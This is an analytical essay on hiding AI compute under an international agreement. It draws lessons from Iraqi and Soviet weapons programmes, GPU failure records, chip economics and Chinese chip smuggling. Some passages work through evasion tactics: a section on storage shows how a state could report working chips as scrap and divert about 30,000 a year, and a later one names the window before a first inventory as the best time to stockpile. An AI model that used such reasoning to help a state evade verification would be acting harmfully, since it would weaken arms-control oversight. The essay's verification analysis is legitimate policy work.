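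In October of that year, the director of a major Soviet research facility defected to Britain, and the following March the British and American governments demanded an end to the programme. A civilian factory next door could hide a plant's purpose from satellites or casual visitors, but hundreds of scientists knew what it was for. Even so, the programme had continued for more than fourteen years after the treaty banning it took effect, and nobody outside Russia knows exactly when it ended. As of 2014, the three main military laboratories were still closed to foreign visitors.

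### Does spoilage explain the choice?

Ekeus argued that Iraq stopped making nerve agents after the Gulf War because they would not keep, and concentrated on design and engineering instead. In a war, he said, Iraq would start production and send the weapons straight to the battlefield. He was responding to critics who asked why nobody had found any weapons, according to AFP's *Former UN weapons inspector defends Iraq war* (2003). That context is a reason for caution, since actual disarmament would explain the absence of weapons equally well.

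The logic behind it is sound, and simple arithmetic shows why. To keep a constant stock, a state must replace whatever spoils:

**yearly production = size of stock ÷ shelf life in years**

For a stock of 100 tonnes, this gives:

| Shelf life | Production needed each year |
|---|---|
| 30 years | about 3 tonnes |
| 5 years | 20 tonnes |
| 2 weeks | 2,600 tonnes |

Every batch also risks exposing the program. In 1979 an accidental release of anthrax from a military institute in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed some 70 people and made Western governments more suspicious. An idle factory avoids most such accidents. If a weapon spoils within weeks, a state would do better to prepare for rapid production than to keep a permanent stock. There is almost no pressure to make that switch when the weapon lasts for decades.

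Iraq's behaviour fits this logic only in part. It gave up nearly all of its nerve agent and its mustard, although spoilage was a reason to give up only the nerve agent. It destroyed some weapons itself in 1991, and the UN supervised the destruction of more than 10,000 mustard shells, most of them in 1993 and 1994. In the summer of 1991 Iraq also destroyed ballistic missiles that could have lasted for years. A government that expects to fight soon can accept a short shelf life, and Iraq had earlier stored nerve agent even though it spoiled. UNSCOM found large amounts of it in 1991.

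Sanctions explain more of this pattern. The Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam's main goal from 1991 to 2003, apart from staying in power, was to get sanctions lifted. Any weapons programme put that at risk, whether its products lasted two weeks or thirty years. The Group attributed the end of chemical weapons production to this goal and to fear of an attack if anyone discovered the weapons. War and inspections had also destroyed almost all of Iraq's production equipment. Carnegie's summary of its findings gives both this loss and the decay of the agents as reasons for the shift to latent capacity.

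Inspectors believed their presence made the difference. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* describes monitoring as a strong deterrent, and Hussein Kamel and other senior Iraqis said the same in interviews. Iraq secretly continued some missile projects in 1992 and 1993 but stopped once monitoring was fully running. It resumed forbidden missile work only between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country. But it did not resume making chemical weapons in those years, so something besides inspection must have held it back. Spoilage may have contributed, because making nerve agent years before a war had little point. The UN also allowed Iraq to build short-range missiles, which gave forbidden missile work a cover that chemical weapons lacked.

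The 2003 invasion tested Ekeus's theory, because this was the war for which Iraq would have been saving its production capacity. Yet the Group found no sign that Iraq started production. The invasion came less than four months after inspectors returned in November 2002, which by the Group's estimates was barely enough time to make mustard and far too little to make nerve agent. Production capacity can replace a stockpile only if the owner gets enough warning, and a rival that sees production starting may attack sooner. Saddam may also have seen little use for the weapons. His former foreign minister Tariq Aziz said that Iraq had not used them in 1991 because its opponents had protective equipment and the United States had threatened retaliation.

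War planning explains the Soviet Union's hidden production capacity better than spoilage does. The government began to hide wartime biological weapons capacity in civilian factories in the 1950s, long before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. It built the plants to supply a long war, which would have required more agent than any peacetime stockpile would have provided, and it kept a stockpile as well. Cost was probably another reason, since making and guarding thousands of tons of agent for a war that might never come would have been expensive. Spoilage would have added to that cost, but the plans would have made sense even if the agent had not spoiled.

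Fear of falling behind the United States may have mattered too. After the American programme ended in 1969, US agents spread false reports that it was continuing in secret. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought this might have prompted the large expansion of Soviet anthrax production. Leitenberg testified that his interviews with former officials had convinced him that the deception did not cause the decision to violate the convention. The two views are compatible, because the false reports could have led the Soviet Union to make more anthrax even if it had other reasons for cheating.

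Perishability therefore affects cheating less than we would expect from the arithmetic. Spoilage made a permanent secret stock of nerve agent impractical for Iraq, but the threat of sanctions and attack was enough to make Iraq give up durable weapons too. The Soviet Union, which faced no inspectors, kept both a stock of biological weapons and the means to replace it.

### Old agents and old chips

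Sarin that has broken down no longer works as a weapon, even against an enemy with no defences, so it loses its threshold value in storage. But until a part fails, an old chip performs as many operations a second as it did when new, so it loses mainly relative value. The formula for replacing spoiled stock therefore applies to chips that break, but not to chips that have merely become slow compared with others.

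The Soviet stock of older bacteria and viruses is a closer match to hidden chips. Those weapons remained dangerous after scientists developed newer ones, and the military kept storing them. A state could likewise keep hidden chips for a task they can still perform, even if it would prefer newer hardware.

A state hiding AI compute would find it harder than Iraq or the Soviet Union did to keep factories in reserve instead of a stockpile. Iraq could draw on an ordinary chemical industry, and the Soviet Union built Stepnogorsk next to a civilian plant that used related technology. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so most states could not restart production by themselves in a crisis. They would have to buy new chips secretly in advance or take over existing data centres.

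## How long AI chips keep working and keep their value

A state that buys AI chips in advance and hides them needs to know how long they will last. Published estimates range from one year to almost a decade, largely because they measure different things. A chip can keep working well and earning money for years after developers stop using it for their largest models.

### Failures on the Titan supercomputer

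The most detailed public record of chips wearing out comes from Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran from 2012 to 2019. Titan had 18,688 graphics processing units (GPUs), the same type of processor as Nvidia's A100 and H100. They were an older Nvidia model, the K20X, and each sat on a card with its own memory and electronics. In *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020) studied service records covering more than 100,000 GPU-years (one GPU-year is one GPU in service for one year).

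*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) covers the 19,319 GPUs that the laboratory had installed before 2016. Of these, 4,220 (22 per cent) failed, and the rest were still working when last observed. A GPU counted as failed if it had a memory error too large to correct automatically or lost its connection to the computer's main processor. Both were typical signs of a broken resistor on the card.

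Dividing failures by total running time gives a rough rate of attrition:

**attrition = failures ÷ GPU-years in service = 4,220 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 4 per cent a year**

The running time includes newer GPUs, but only a few of those failed, so they would not change the result much.

A far higher figure also comes from Titan. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that the world's stock of computing hardware shrinks by 30 per cent a year. It divides one by 2.8, the average number of years before a Titan GPU failed, to get roughly 0.3. This method works only if 2.8 years is the average life of all the GPUs, including those that never failed. That can't be right, because at such a rate nearly 60 per cent would have failed within three years. The 2.8 years probably describes only the GPUs that did fail. *GATE* also presents its 30 per cent as covering both obsolescence and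 failure, although the calculation uses only failures. The figure may be a fair guess at how fast hardware loses economic value, but it is much too high as a failure rate for chips.

Even the 4 per cent is an average over a very uneven history, which Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues describe in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*. At first Titan had about one GPU failure a week, or 0.3 per cent a year, which was better than the laboratory had expected. Failures began to climb in July 2015. At the peak Titan was losing 12 GPUs a day, a rate of 23 per cent a year. By then the machine had been in service for three and a half years.

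The fault was in the card, not the GPU chip itself. *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System*, by Wang, Oral and colleagues, reports that the cards contained a resistor that lacked protection against sulphur. Silver sulphide formed on the resistor and eventually broke the circuit. Heat was the main contributor, so GPUs near the top of a cabinet failed sooner than those lower down. Nvidia had stopped making the K20X by the time engineers found the cause in late 2016. The laboratory still found or commissioned enough replacements to change 9,500 GPUs by July 2017, using a prediction model from Nvidia to choose which ones to replace.

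A state with a hidden stock could not ask the manufacturer to diagnose a defect or make more cards. If it had bought a single model, one shared defect could ruin much of the stock years after the purchase. It could reduce this risk by hoarding several models or buying more chips than it needed.

### Failures among A100s and H100s

Researchers still use the Titan data to study how GPUs age. *SSH-Net* (2026), for example, uses a new method to predict failures among the same 19,319 GPUs. Public records for newer chips are much shorter but show lower failure rates.

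*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) tracked 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days on Delta, a research computer at the University of Illinois. Engineers replaced four of the A100s and two of the H100s, or about 0.4 and 0.8 per cent a year. These estimates are loose because there were so few replacements, and the true rate for the H100s could plausibly be as high as 3 per cent a year. Delta's GPUs were also busy only about half the time, and 146 days is far too short to reveal a defect like Titan's, which did most of its damage in the fourth year.

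The same A100s logged 14,821 errors, or about 3,700 for every GPU that engineers replaced. Most errors end the running program or require someone to restart the machine, but leave the GPU usable. When part of an A100's or H100's memory goes bad, the GPU can switch to a spare row of memory cells. In one case on Delta, this repair put a group of GPUs out of service for 19 hours before they returned to service. A few bad cards can produce most of the errors. In an earlier version of the study, which included Delta's testing phase, a single GPU accounted for 99 per cent of the 38,905 errors of one type.

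A widely quoted figure from Meta counts interruptions to training rather than dead chips. While training Llama 3 in 2024, the company recorded 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. The GPUs in a large training run constantly exchange results, so a fault in one of them, a network cable or the software can stop them all. Meta traced somewhat more than half of the stoppages to GPUs or their memory. Attrition would have been 17 per cent a year if every stoppage had meant a dead GPU, and about 10 per cent if only the GPU and memory faults had been permanent. Delta's records suggest that most such faults are not permanent.

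Stoppages delay a training run because engineers have to restart it from the last saved copy of the model. They would be less of a problem for a small hidden cluster, since 5,000 H100s would stop about once every ten hours at Meta's rate. A cheater would also need some spare machines. Cui and colleagues estimate that a large job needs about 5 per cent more GPUs than it uses to keep running almost without a break.

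The published numbers differ so much because they count different events at different ages:

| Evidence | What it counts | Equivalent yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Titan, early years | GPU failures | 0.3% |
| Delta, A100s | GPUs replaced | 0.4% |
| Delta, H100s | GPUs replaced | 0.8% |
| Titan, whole service life | GPUs that failed at least once | about 4% |
| Llama 3 training run | All unplanned stoppages | 17% |
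| Titan, at the peak | GPUs lost, mostly to one defect | 23% |
| *GATE* | One divided by 2.8 years | about 30% |

Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University, cites an even lower estimate in *Lifespan of AI Chips* (2025). An unnamed Google architect thought that a GPU in typical AI use lasts one or two years, and three at most. AI training may wear chips out faster than the mixed scientific work on Delta and Titan. But an anonymous remark is weak evidence against thousands of service records, and more than three-quarters of Titan's older GPUs had not failed when last observed, despite the defect.

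If 1 per cent of chips failed each year, a hidden stock of 100,000 would still have about 90,000 working after ten years. At 4 per cent it would have about 66,000, and at 30 per cent fewer than 3,000. The two lower rates are better supported by the evidence, and both are below the 5.5 per cent a year at which a warhead's tritium decays. Physical failure alone would therefore not stop a state from keeping chips for a decade, unless the chips happened to have a defect.

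### Chips in storage

All these rates are for chips that are powered on. The closest evidence on idle chips again comes from Titan, where Wang and colleagues report that the defective cards failed even when no program was using them, as long as current was flowing. Leaving a GPU switched on but unused would therefore not protect it from this type of fault.

Storing chips without power might make them last longer, and would also avoid the heat that did so much damage on the Titan supercomputer. But moist or polluted air can corrode metal even without a current, so a hoarder would need good packaging and dry storage.

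Most of the worst memory errors on Delta appeared during testing, when engineers could find and replace the faulty GPUs before regular work began. A state that puts new chips straight into storage will not discover its faulty ones until it breaks out. It could run the chips for a few weeks first, but this requires a working data centre and gives others another chance to notice.

Attrition also matters for chips that a state has declared, because a data centre operator can report working chips as scrap. Suppose a country has declared one million chips and loses 1 per cent of them a year, but inspectors would believe a reported loss of 4 per cent. It could divert 30,000 chips a year without arousing suspicion. If these were H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 97 days. Inspectors could prevent this by asking to see every card reported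 dead and checking its serial number. If they had to rely on statistics instead, they would need much better failure data than anyone has published for recent chips.

### How long chips stay at the frontier

Developers stop training their biggest models on a chip long before most copies of it fail. Epoch AI has measured the "frontier lifespan" of commercial chip designs, which is the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model known to have used it. It counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute at publication.

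The researchers had to decide when a chip design had left the frontier. They found that 95 per cent of the gaps between successive frontier models trained on the same design were no longer than seven months, so they assumed that a design unused for longer than that would not return. They left designs with more recent use out of the calculation.

Five chip designs, from Nvidia's V100 of 2017 onwards, had finished their time at the frontier. They spent a median of 3.9 years there, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. The median for seven older designs was 2.6 years. Epoch AI considers the newer group a better guide to the future because AI training had by then become an industry that used a few designs in large numbers. Each newer design was used to train an average of 9.3 frontier models, compared with 2.1 for each older one.

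Five designs is a small sample, and the method has biases in both directions. Developers often publish a model weeks or months after they finish training it, which makes the estimated lifespans slightly too long. Leaving out designs still in use probably makes the lifespans too short, since the longest-lasting designs are the most likely to be missing. Epoch AI also could not identify the hardware behind some models, though it thought only nine of these could affect the result.

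The 3.9 years begin when the manufacturer releases the design, not when a state buys the chip. A state that hoards chips bought two years after their release would have only about two years before the design left the frontier. That is short compared with the life of an international agreement, or with the 85 to 100 years that US officials once gave as the minimum life of a plutonium pit.

A chip design that has left the frontier keeps its threshold value. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 A100s could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 93 days, while the same number of H100s would take 29. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, yet according to Kaplan's account of Anthropic's training, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The frontier lifespan therefore matters mainly to a state that wants to compete with the leading developers.

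### What each new generation adds

Nvidia's published specifications show how quickly the competition improves. The speeds below are for the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use in training, and the power is the maximum for each chip. The last two columns show what a state would need to complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days at 40 per cent utilisation:

| Chip | Year announced | Trillion operations a second | Power | Chips needed | Power for all chips |
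|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 watts | 317,000 | 127 megawatts |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 700 watts | 100,000 | 70 megawatts |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 1,000 watts | 44,000 | 44 megawatts |

The H100 is 3.2 times as fast as the A100, and the B200 is 2.3 times as fast as the H100. Energy efficiency improves more slowly, by factors of 1.8 and then 1.6, because each new chip also draws more power.

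Computing per dollar has improved least steadily. An H100 costs about $30,000, and an A100 costs about a third as much, according to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, a follow-up by Kshirsagar. At those prices, the H100 offers hardly more computing per dollar than the A100. Nvidia's chief executive said in 2024 that the B200 would cost $30,000 to $40,000. At that price, it would offer roughly twice as much computing per dollar as the H100.

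The debate about chip lifespans also includes claims of much larger improvements. Kshirsagar writes that Nvidia's GB200, which combines B200-generation GPUs with a conventional processor, is four to five times as fast as the H100 at inference (running a trained model). In a later article, he gives a 25-fold gain in efficiency for the whole generation. Gains in inference can be larger because newer chips can work with less precise numbers and have faster connections and more memory. The smaller gains in the table are a safer basis for judging how well an old stock of chips could train a new model.

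Old chips also make a hidden site easier to find. A state that used A100s for the run in the table would need seven times as many chips as one with B200s, and nearly three times as much electricity, before counting cooling and other equipment. These needs do not grow as the A100s age, so the stock keeps its threshold value. But a state that waits and buys newer chips can fit the same capability into a smaller building with a smaller power supply, so it has a reason to renew its stock even if it is not trying to match the frontier.

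Software support for an AI chip usually outlasts the chip's time at the frontier. In 2025, eight years after launching the V100, Nvidia dropped that chip's generation from new versions of CUDA, the software developers use to program its chips. If Nvidia treats the A100 the same way, support will end around 2028. The chips will still run older versions of CUDA, and a secret programme might prefer to keep its software unchanged anyway. But if it wanted to copy a training method written for newer software and chips, its engineers would have to adapt the method themselves, which takes time and expertise.

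### What old chips earn

Rental prices are one measure of how much value old chips keep, because customers who rent GPUs by the hour from cloud companies can switch to newer ones when the old ones are no longer good value. At the peak of the market, an H100 cost more than $8 an hour. By 17 December 2025 the price had fallen by about three-quarters to $2.10, and an A100 cost $1.35, according to an index from the price-tracking firm Silicon Data, quoted by Princeton CITP.

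The fall added to a dispute over how companies account for AI chips. Firms depreciate equipment, which means they spread its cost over the years they expect to use it. Large cloud companies use five or six years for AI chips. Kshirsagar argues that wear and obsolescence limit the chips' useful life to one to three years, and the investor Michael Burry has raised similar concerns.

The choice has a large effect on reported profits. Kshirsagar uses the example of Microsoft, which was spending roughly $80 billion a year on AI infrastructure, and assumes that half of it went on computing hardware. Spreading the cost of that $40 billion of hardware over three years gives an annual expense of about $13 billion. Spreading it over six years cuts the annual expense in half, so the company appears more profitable in the early years. He worries that this lets the largest firms charge artificially low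 prices while they win customers, which smaller competitors cannot afford to do.

Nvidia answered that chips stay useful after the leading developers replace them. Other customers buy or rent the old chips for inference and scientific computing, which need less speed than training the largest models. Enough such customers can justify depreciating a chip over five or six years, even though the leading developers use it for less time than that.

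In its reply, Princeton CITP accepts the principle but doubts that there are enough customers for used chips. Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data centre equipment a year, far more than the traditional buyers of used chips could absorb, and it was releasing new designs about once a year. Anyone who buys a used H100 also needs power, cooling and skilled staff, and the firms that have these are mostly the ones trying to sell. Where electricity is limited, a company may replace working chips with new ones that earn more from the same power supply.

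Kshirsagar thought rents in late 2025 confirmed his argument. The A100 is slower than the H100 and was much cheaper to buy, so he expected a larger gap between their rents if the second-hand market worked as Nvidia described. He thought both rents had fallen to little more than the cost of operating the chips.

A rough calculation suggests that this goes too far. An H100 draws 0.7 kilowatts, or about 1.4 with cooling and the rest of the server included. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that power costs 14 cents an hour. Staff, buildings and network equipment cost extra, but the chip rented for $2.10 an hour, 15 times the cost of its electricity. At that rate, an H100 in constant use would bring in about $18,400 a year, against a purchase price of around $30,000. An A100 would bring in about $11,800, more than the $10,000 or so that it cost. These figures show that a five-year-old design was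 still well worth running. They do not show that the cloud companies' accounts are right, because few chips are in constant use and the buyer also has to pay for the server around them.

The small gap between the two rents has another explanation. An H100 does about three times as much work as an A100 but cost only 1.6 times as much to rent, so A100 customers were paying about twice as much per operation. Some may have needed a whole GPU for a small task and had no use for the extra speed. Others may have had software that already worked well on A100s and saw no reason to change it.

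Rents for both chips rose again in 2026, although newer, more efficient ones were widely available by then. Princeton CITP had predicted that H100s would become uneconomical in data centres with limited power once the B200's generation was available in large numbers. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, has a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the design's launch. The customer evidently does not expect the chips to fail or become useless soon, but it may have signed during a shortage, and one contract is weak evidence about the whole market.

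### Higher prices and a smaller share

An old chip's rental price can rise even as its share of the world's computing power falls. The price depends on how much computing customers want compared with how much the world's chips can supply. When demand grows faster than supply, customers who cannot get new chips bid up the price of old ones. The chip's share depends only on supply, so it falls whenever manufacturers add new chips.

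Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s in a world with computing power equal to ten million of them, or 1 per cent of the total. A year later the world's stock has doubled, but demand has grown even faster, and the rent for an H100 has risen from $2.10 to $2.50 an hour. The company earns 19 per cent more from the same chips, but its share of the world's computing power has fallen to 0.5 per cent.

A government that hides chips to keep up with rivals is in the same position as this company, but without the income. Its chips have a high price because other people could use them, but that doesn't help the government catch up with its rivals.

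Market value makes it more expensive to leave chips idle. At a rental price of $2.10 an hour per chip, a state with 100,000 idle H100s would forgo up to $1.8 billion in rent a year, before operating costs. Plutonium has no comparable legal market, so a government loses little income by leaving it in a vault. A state could avoid part of this loss by using its undeclared chips for ordinary commercial work until it needed them. But the chips would then be in a running data centre with customers, staff and an electricity bill, which would make them much easier to find than chips in crates.

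High prices also make covert procurement more expensive and smuggling more profitable, but they help inspectors who suspect that an operator is reporting working chips as scrap. Customers still pay for six-year-old A100s, so a data centre that scraps three-year-old H100s in bulk is giving up a great deal of money, and inspectors have good reason to ask where the chips went. If chips were worthless after three years, an operator could retire thousands at that age without having to explain why.

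## Hoarding and smuggling of AI chips in China since 2022

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies have responded by stockpiling chips, smuggling them, renting them abroad and making their own. Unlike a party to a treaty, China never agreed to these restrictions, and selling a restricted chip is legal inside the country. Buyers therefore have to hide their purchases from foreign suppliers and governments, but not from inspectors at home. The case is still the best real record of what buyers do when chips are both scarce and ageing.

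### Four years of changing rules

The first controls limited a chip's processing power and the speed at which it can exchange data with other chips. They blocked Nvidia's A100 and its forthcoming H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but nearly the same processing power, and kept selling to China legally. US officials knew by December 2022 that the controls would not work as intended, but took until October 2023 to block the new chips too, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published in early 2025 by the Washington think tank CSIS. In December 2024 the US government restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that AI chips need. In January 2025 it made advanced chips much harder for Chinese companies to order from foreign factories.

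In April 2025 the US government restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. It lifted the restriction in July, but China then limited imports of the chip. Later that year the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, an improved H100, to China with a 25 per cent tariff. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) limited licensed shipments of each product to half of what US customers received.

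China had bought none of these chips by late April 2026, according to *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony to a US congressional commission. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

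On 16 November, the day before Nvidia announced this, the US government issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in foreign data centres. The rule also requires new licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met three days later but left the dispute over chips unresolved. As of December 2026, Chinese companies therefore have far fewer legal ways to buy or rent Nvidia's best chips than they had a few months earlier.

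### A hedge fund's A100s

The best-known Chinese chip hoard began as an ordinary investment. High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses AI to trade, had bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, a few months before the first controls. Only four other companies in China, all large technology firms, had as many. High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, later said he had wanted to run larger experiments. In 2023 he founded the AI developer DeepSeek, which could draw on the fund's computing power from the start.

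DeepSeek moved its largest training run to a newer chip within about two and a half years of High-Flyer's A100 purchases. It trained V3, released in December 2024, on H800s. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis still counted 10,000 A100s among DeepSeek's roughly 60,000 chips in early 2025.

DeepSeek could still have trained V3 on the old A100 chips. V3's final training run took 2.79 million hours of H800 time. An H800 has about the same processing power as an H100, or 3.2 times that of an A100, so the same work would have taken about 8.8 million A100-hours, or about 37 days on 10,000 chips. It would probably have taken longer, because DeepSeek saved time with a form of 8-bit arithmetic that the A100 lacks. But CSIS judged DeepSeek's models broadly comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024, so a stock of chips from 2022 would still have been enough to train a strong model more than two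 years later.

The hoard stayed valuable for longer because DeepSeek found ways to train good models with less computing and because the controls made better chips hard to get. Liang said in July 2024 that bans on chip shipments were DeepSeek's problem and that money never had been. The H800s also stayed useful after Chinese companies could no longer buy them. They were on sale for only about a year, but DeepSeek was still using them for its best models more than a year after sales ended.

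### Huawei's dies and memory

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, stockpiled parts. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had produced more than 2 million dies for Huawei's Ascend 910B in violation of US controls. A die is the bare piece of silicon that does the calculations. Each Ascend 910C combines two of these dies with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so Huawei had enough dies for a million 910Cs. About a quarter fail during assembly, which leaves roughly 750,000.

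Each 910C has about 60 per cent of an H100's performance when running a trained model, so the stock was equivalent to around 450,000 H100s for that purpose. The largest AI cluster operating in early 2025, owned by the American company xAI, had 200,000 H100s, according to CSIS. But DeepSeek tested Huawei's chips and found them unattractive for training.

The dies are useless without high-bandwidth memory (HBM). News of the US restrictions on HBM leaked in August 2024, four months before they took effect, which gave Huawei time to stock up. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei had enough for at least a year of planned production. That supply would have run out around the end of 2025 or somewhat later. Memory has remained a bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this share could fall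 to around 1 per cent by 2028 without foreign memory.

The figures for Huawei's stocks come from unnamed sources, so they are less certain than DeepSeek's published training time. If they are right, the memory stayed valuable for about as long as Huawei's supply lasted, and obsolescence had little effect. A state that hoards chip parts therefore needs matching amounts of each, because the part that runs out first limits how many chips it can make.

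High-Flyer and Huawei both put their stocks to use quickly rather than storing finished chips for an emergency. Many other AI chips in China sat idle, mostly because of poor planning. Local operators had built small data centres that attracted few customers, and Huawei's chips had too little compatible software. A government could requisition such chips in a crisis, but it would have to gather them from many sites and connect them before using them for one large training run.

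### Estimates of smuggled chips

Smugglers added a steady flow of newer hardware. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, gave the first detailed estimate, with a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The researchers simulated two kinds of smuggling, small purchases from resellers and large ones by cloud companies, using random values for the number and size of orders. They took these values from news reports where they could and guessed where they could not. They estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 per cent of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a median of 10 per cent.

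Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which covers 2024 and 2025, estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of China's total AI compute and 3 per cent of the world's.

Epoch AI calculated the total in two ways. It began with chips that had gone missing outside China, according to indictments and news reports, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. In simplified form, the calculation is:

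**smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that reached China ÷ detection rate**

Estimates of total smuggling depend most on the detection rate, which is unknown. Suppose that 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China. If investigators and journalists detect 10 per cent of smuggling, the true total is 1.5 million. At 25 per cent it is 600,000, and at 80 per cent it is about 190,000. Epoch AI used a median detection rate of 25 per cent and arrived at a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents. It based the rate partly on research into how often tax evasion and corporate fraud come to light, though those crimes are only loosely comparable to chip smuggling.

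The other calculation used reports about China's grey market. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each sold in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. The result was 700,000, with an even wider range. The final figure combines the two calculations, with more weight on the first.

Epoch AI compared its results with those of CNAS and of an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, who used the CNAS estimate for 2024 and added one for 2025. The table gives medians in H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets. Medians for single years do not add up exactly to the median for both:

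| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | CNAS figure | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three rely on many of the same news reports and Epoch AI modelled its grey-market calculation on CNAS's. Two cases also account for nearly 90 per cent of the roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, and no court has settled either. In the larger case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. In the indictment, they explicitly allege that $510 million of it reached China.

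In the other large case, Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centres. Epoch AI listed the missing 50,000 as allegedly diverted, though its simulations allowed that none had gone to China. In November 2026 Megaspeed announced an audit of its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If the audit found all 50,000, the total number of allegedly diverted chips would fall by about 40 per cent.

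Customs records provide evidence of smuggling that does not depend on investigators. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI found this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap supports large-scale smuggling but does not prove it, because trade records can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as differences in how two countries classify goods that pass through a third.

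### Mostly new chips, but not only

If buyers care about obsolescence, smugglers should carry mainly the newest generation, and in 2024 they largely did. Epoch AI estimates that 83 per cent of the smuggled chips were from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200 and was then the newest available in quantity. CNAS put the share at 67 per cent. Most of the others were A100s.

The newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025. Each Blackwell chip has the computing power of two or more H100s, so Blackwells supplied about 70 per cent of the smuggled computing power. Smugglers moved about two-thirds more chips than in 2024 but three times as much computing power. A Financial Times investigation of the grey market in mid-2025 found that buyers wanted the B200 most.

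These figures fit the obsolescence argument, but there are other reasons to smuggle new chips. If the risk of getting caught depends on the number of boxes, faster chips give a smuggler more computing power for the same risk. New chips are also the ones manufacturers have available to sell. A state that wanted only enough computing power for one model would have the same reasons to choose new chips, and would also save electricity. Half of the chips smuggled in 2025 belonged to a generation that Nvidia announced in 2022, so older hardware still had buyers.

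Demand for smuggled chips also depended on what Chinese companies could buy legally. While the A800 and H800 were on sale, there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling because the legal chips were good enough. In October 2023, CNAS (2023) predicted that demand would grow. The controls set a fixed limit on performance while chips elsewhere kept improving, with performance per dollar doubling roughly every two years, so the gain from smuggling would increase. Smuggling did grow, partly because the rules changed. During the three months in 2025 when the US restricted the H20, smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of chips, according to the Financial Times.

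Buyers can also keep up by renting chips. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips, and quotes an export lawyer who thinks this may have happened in data centres outside China. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026), by Grunewald, who also worked on the CNAS estimate, says that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. A company that rents can switch to newer chips when its contract ends, leaving the owner with the old ones. However, the owner has a record of the company's use and can cut it off.

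### Stocking up before a deadline

Chinese companies stocked up when they expected a restriction. Huawei stockpiled memory in the second half of 2024, and SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, bought Dutch lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, before the Netherlands restricted them in 2023. Once a restriction on finished chips was in force, companies bought them continuously through smugglers. This suggests that the months between the announcement of an AI agreement and its first inventory would be the most attractive time to build a hidden stock.

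The record is less informative about a government that wants chips for a secret programme. Most of these buyers were companies that wanted to earn money or compete with American developers, so they had good reason to use each chip immediately. They also paid perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the normal price for the newest hardware on the grey market. A government preparing for one forbidden training run might accept older chips and a long wait.

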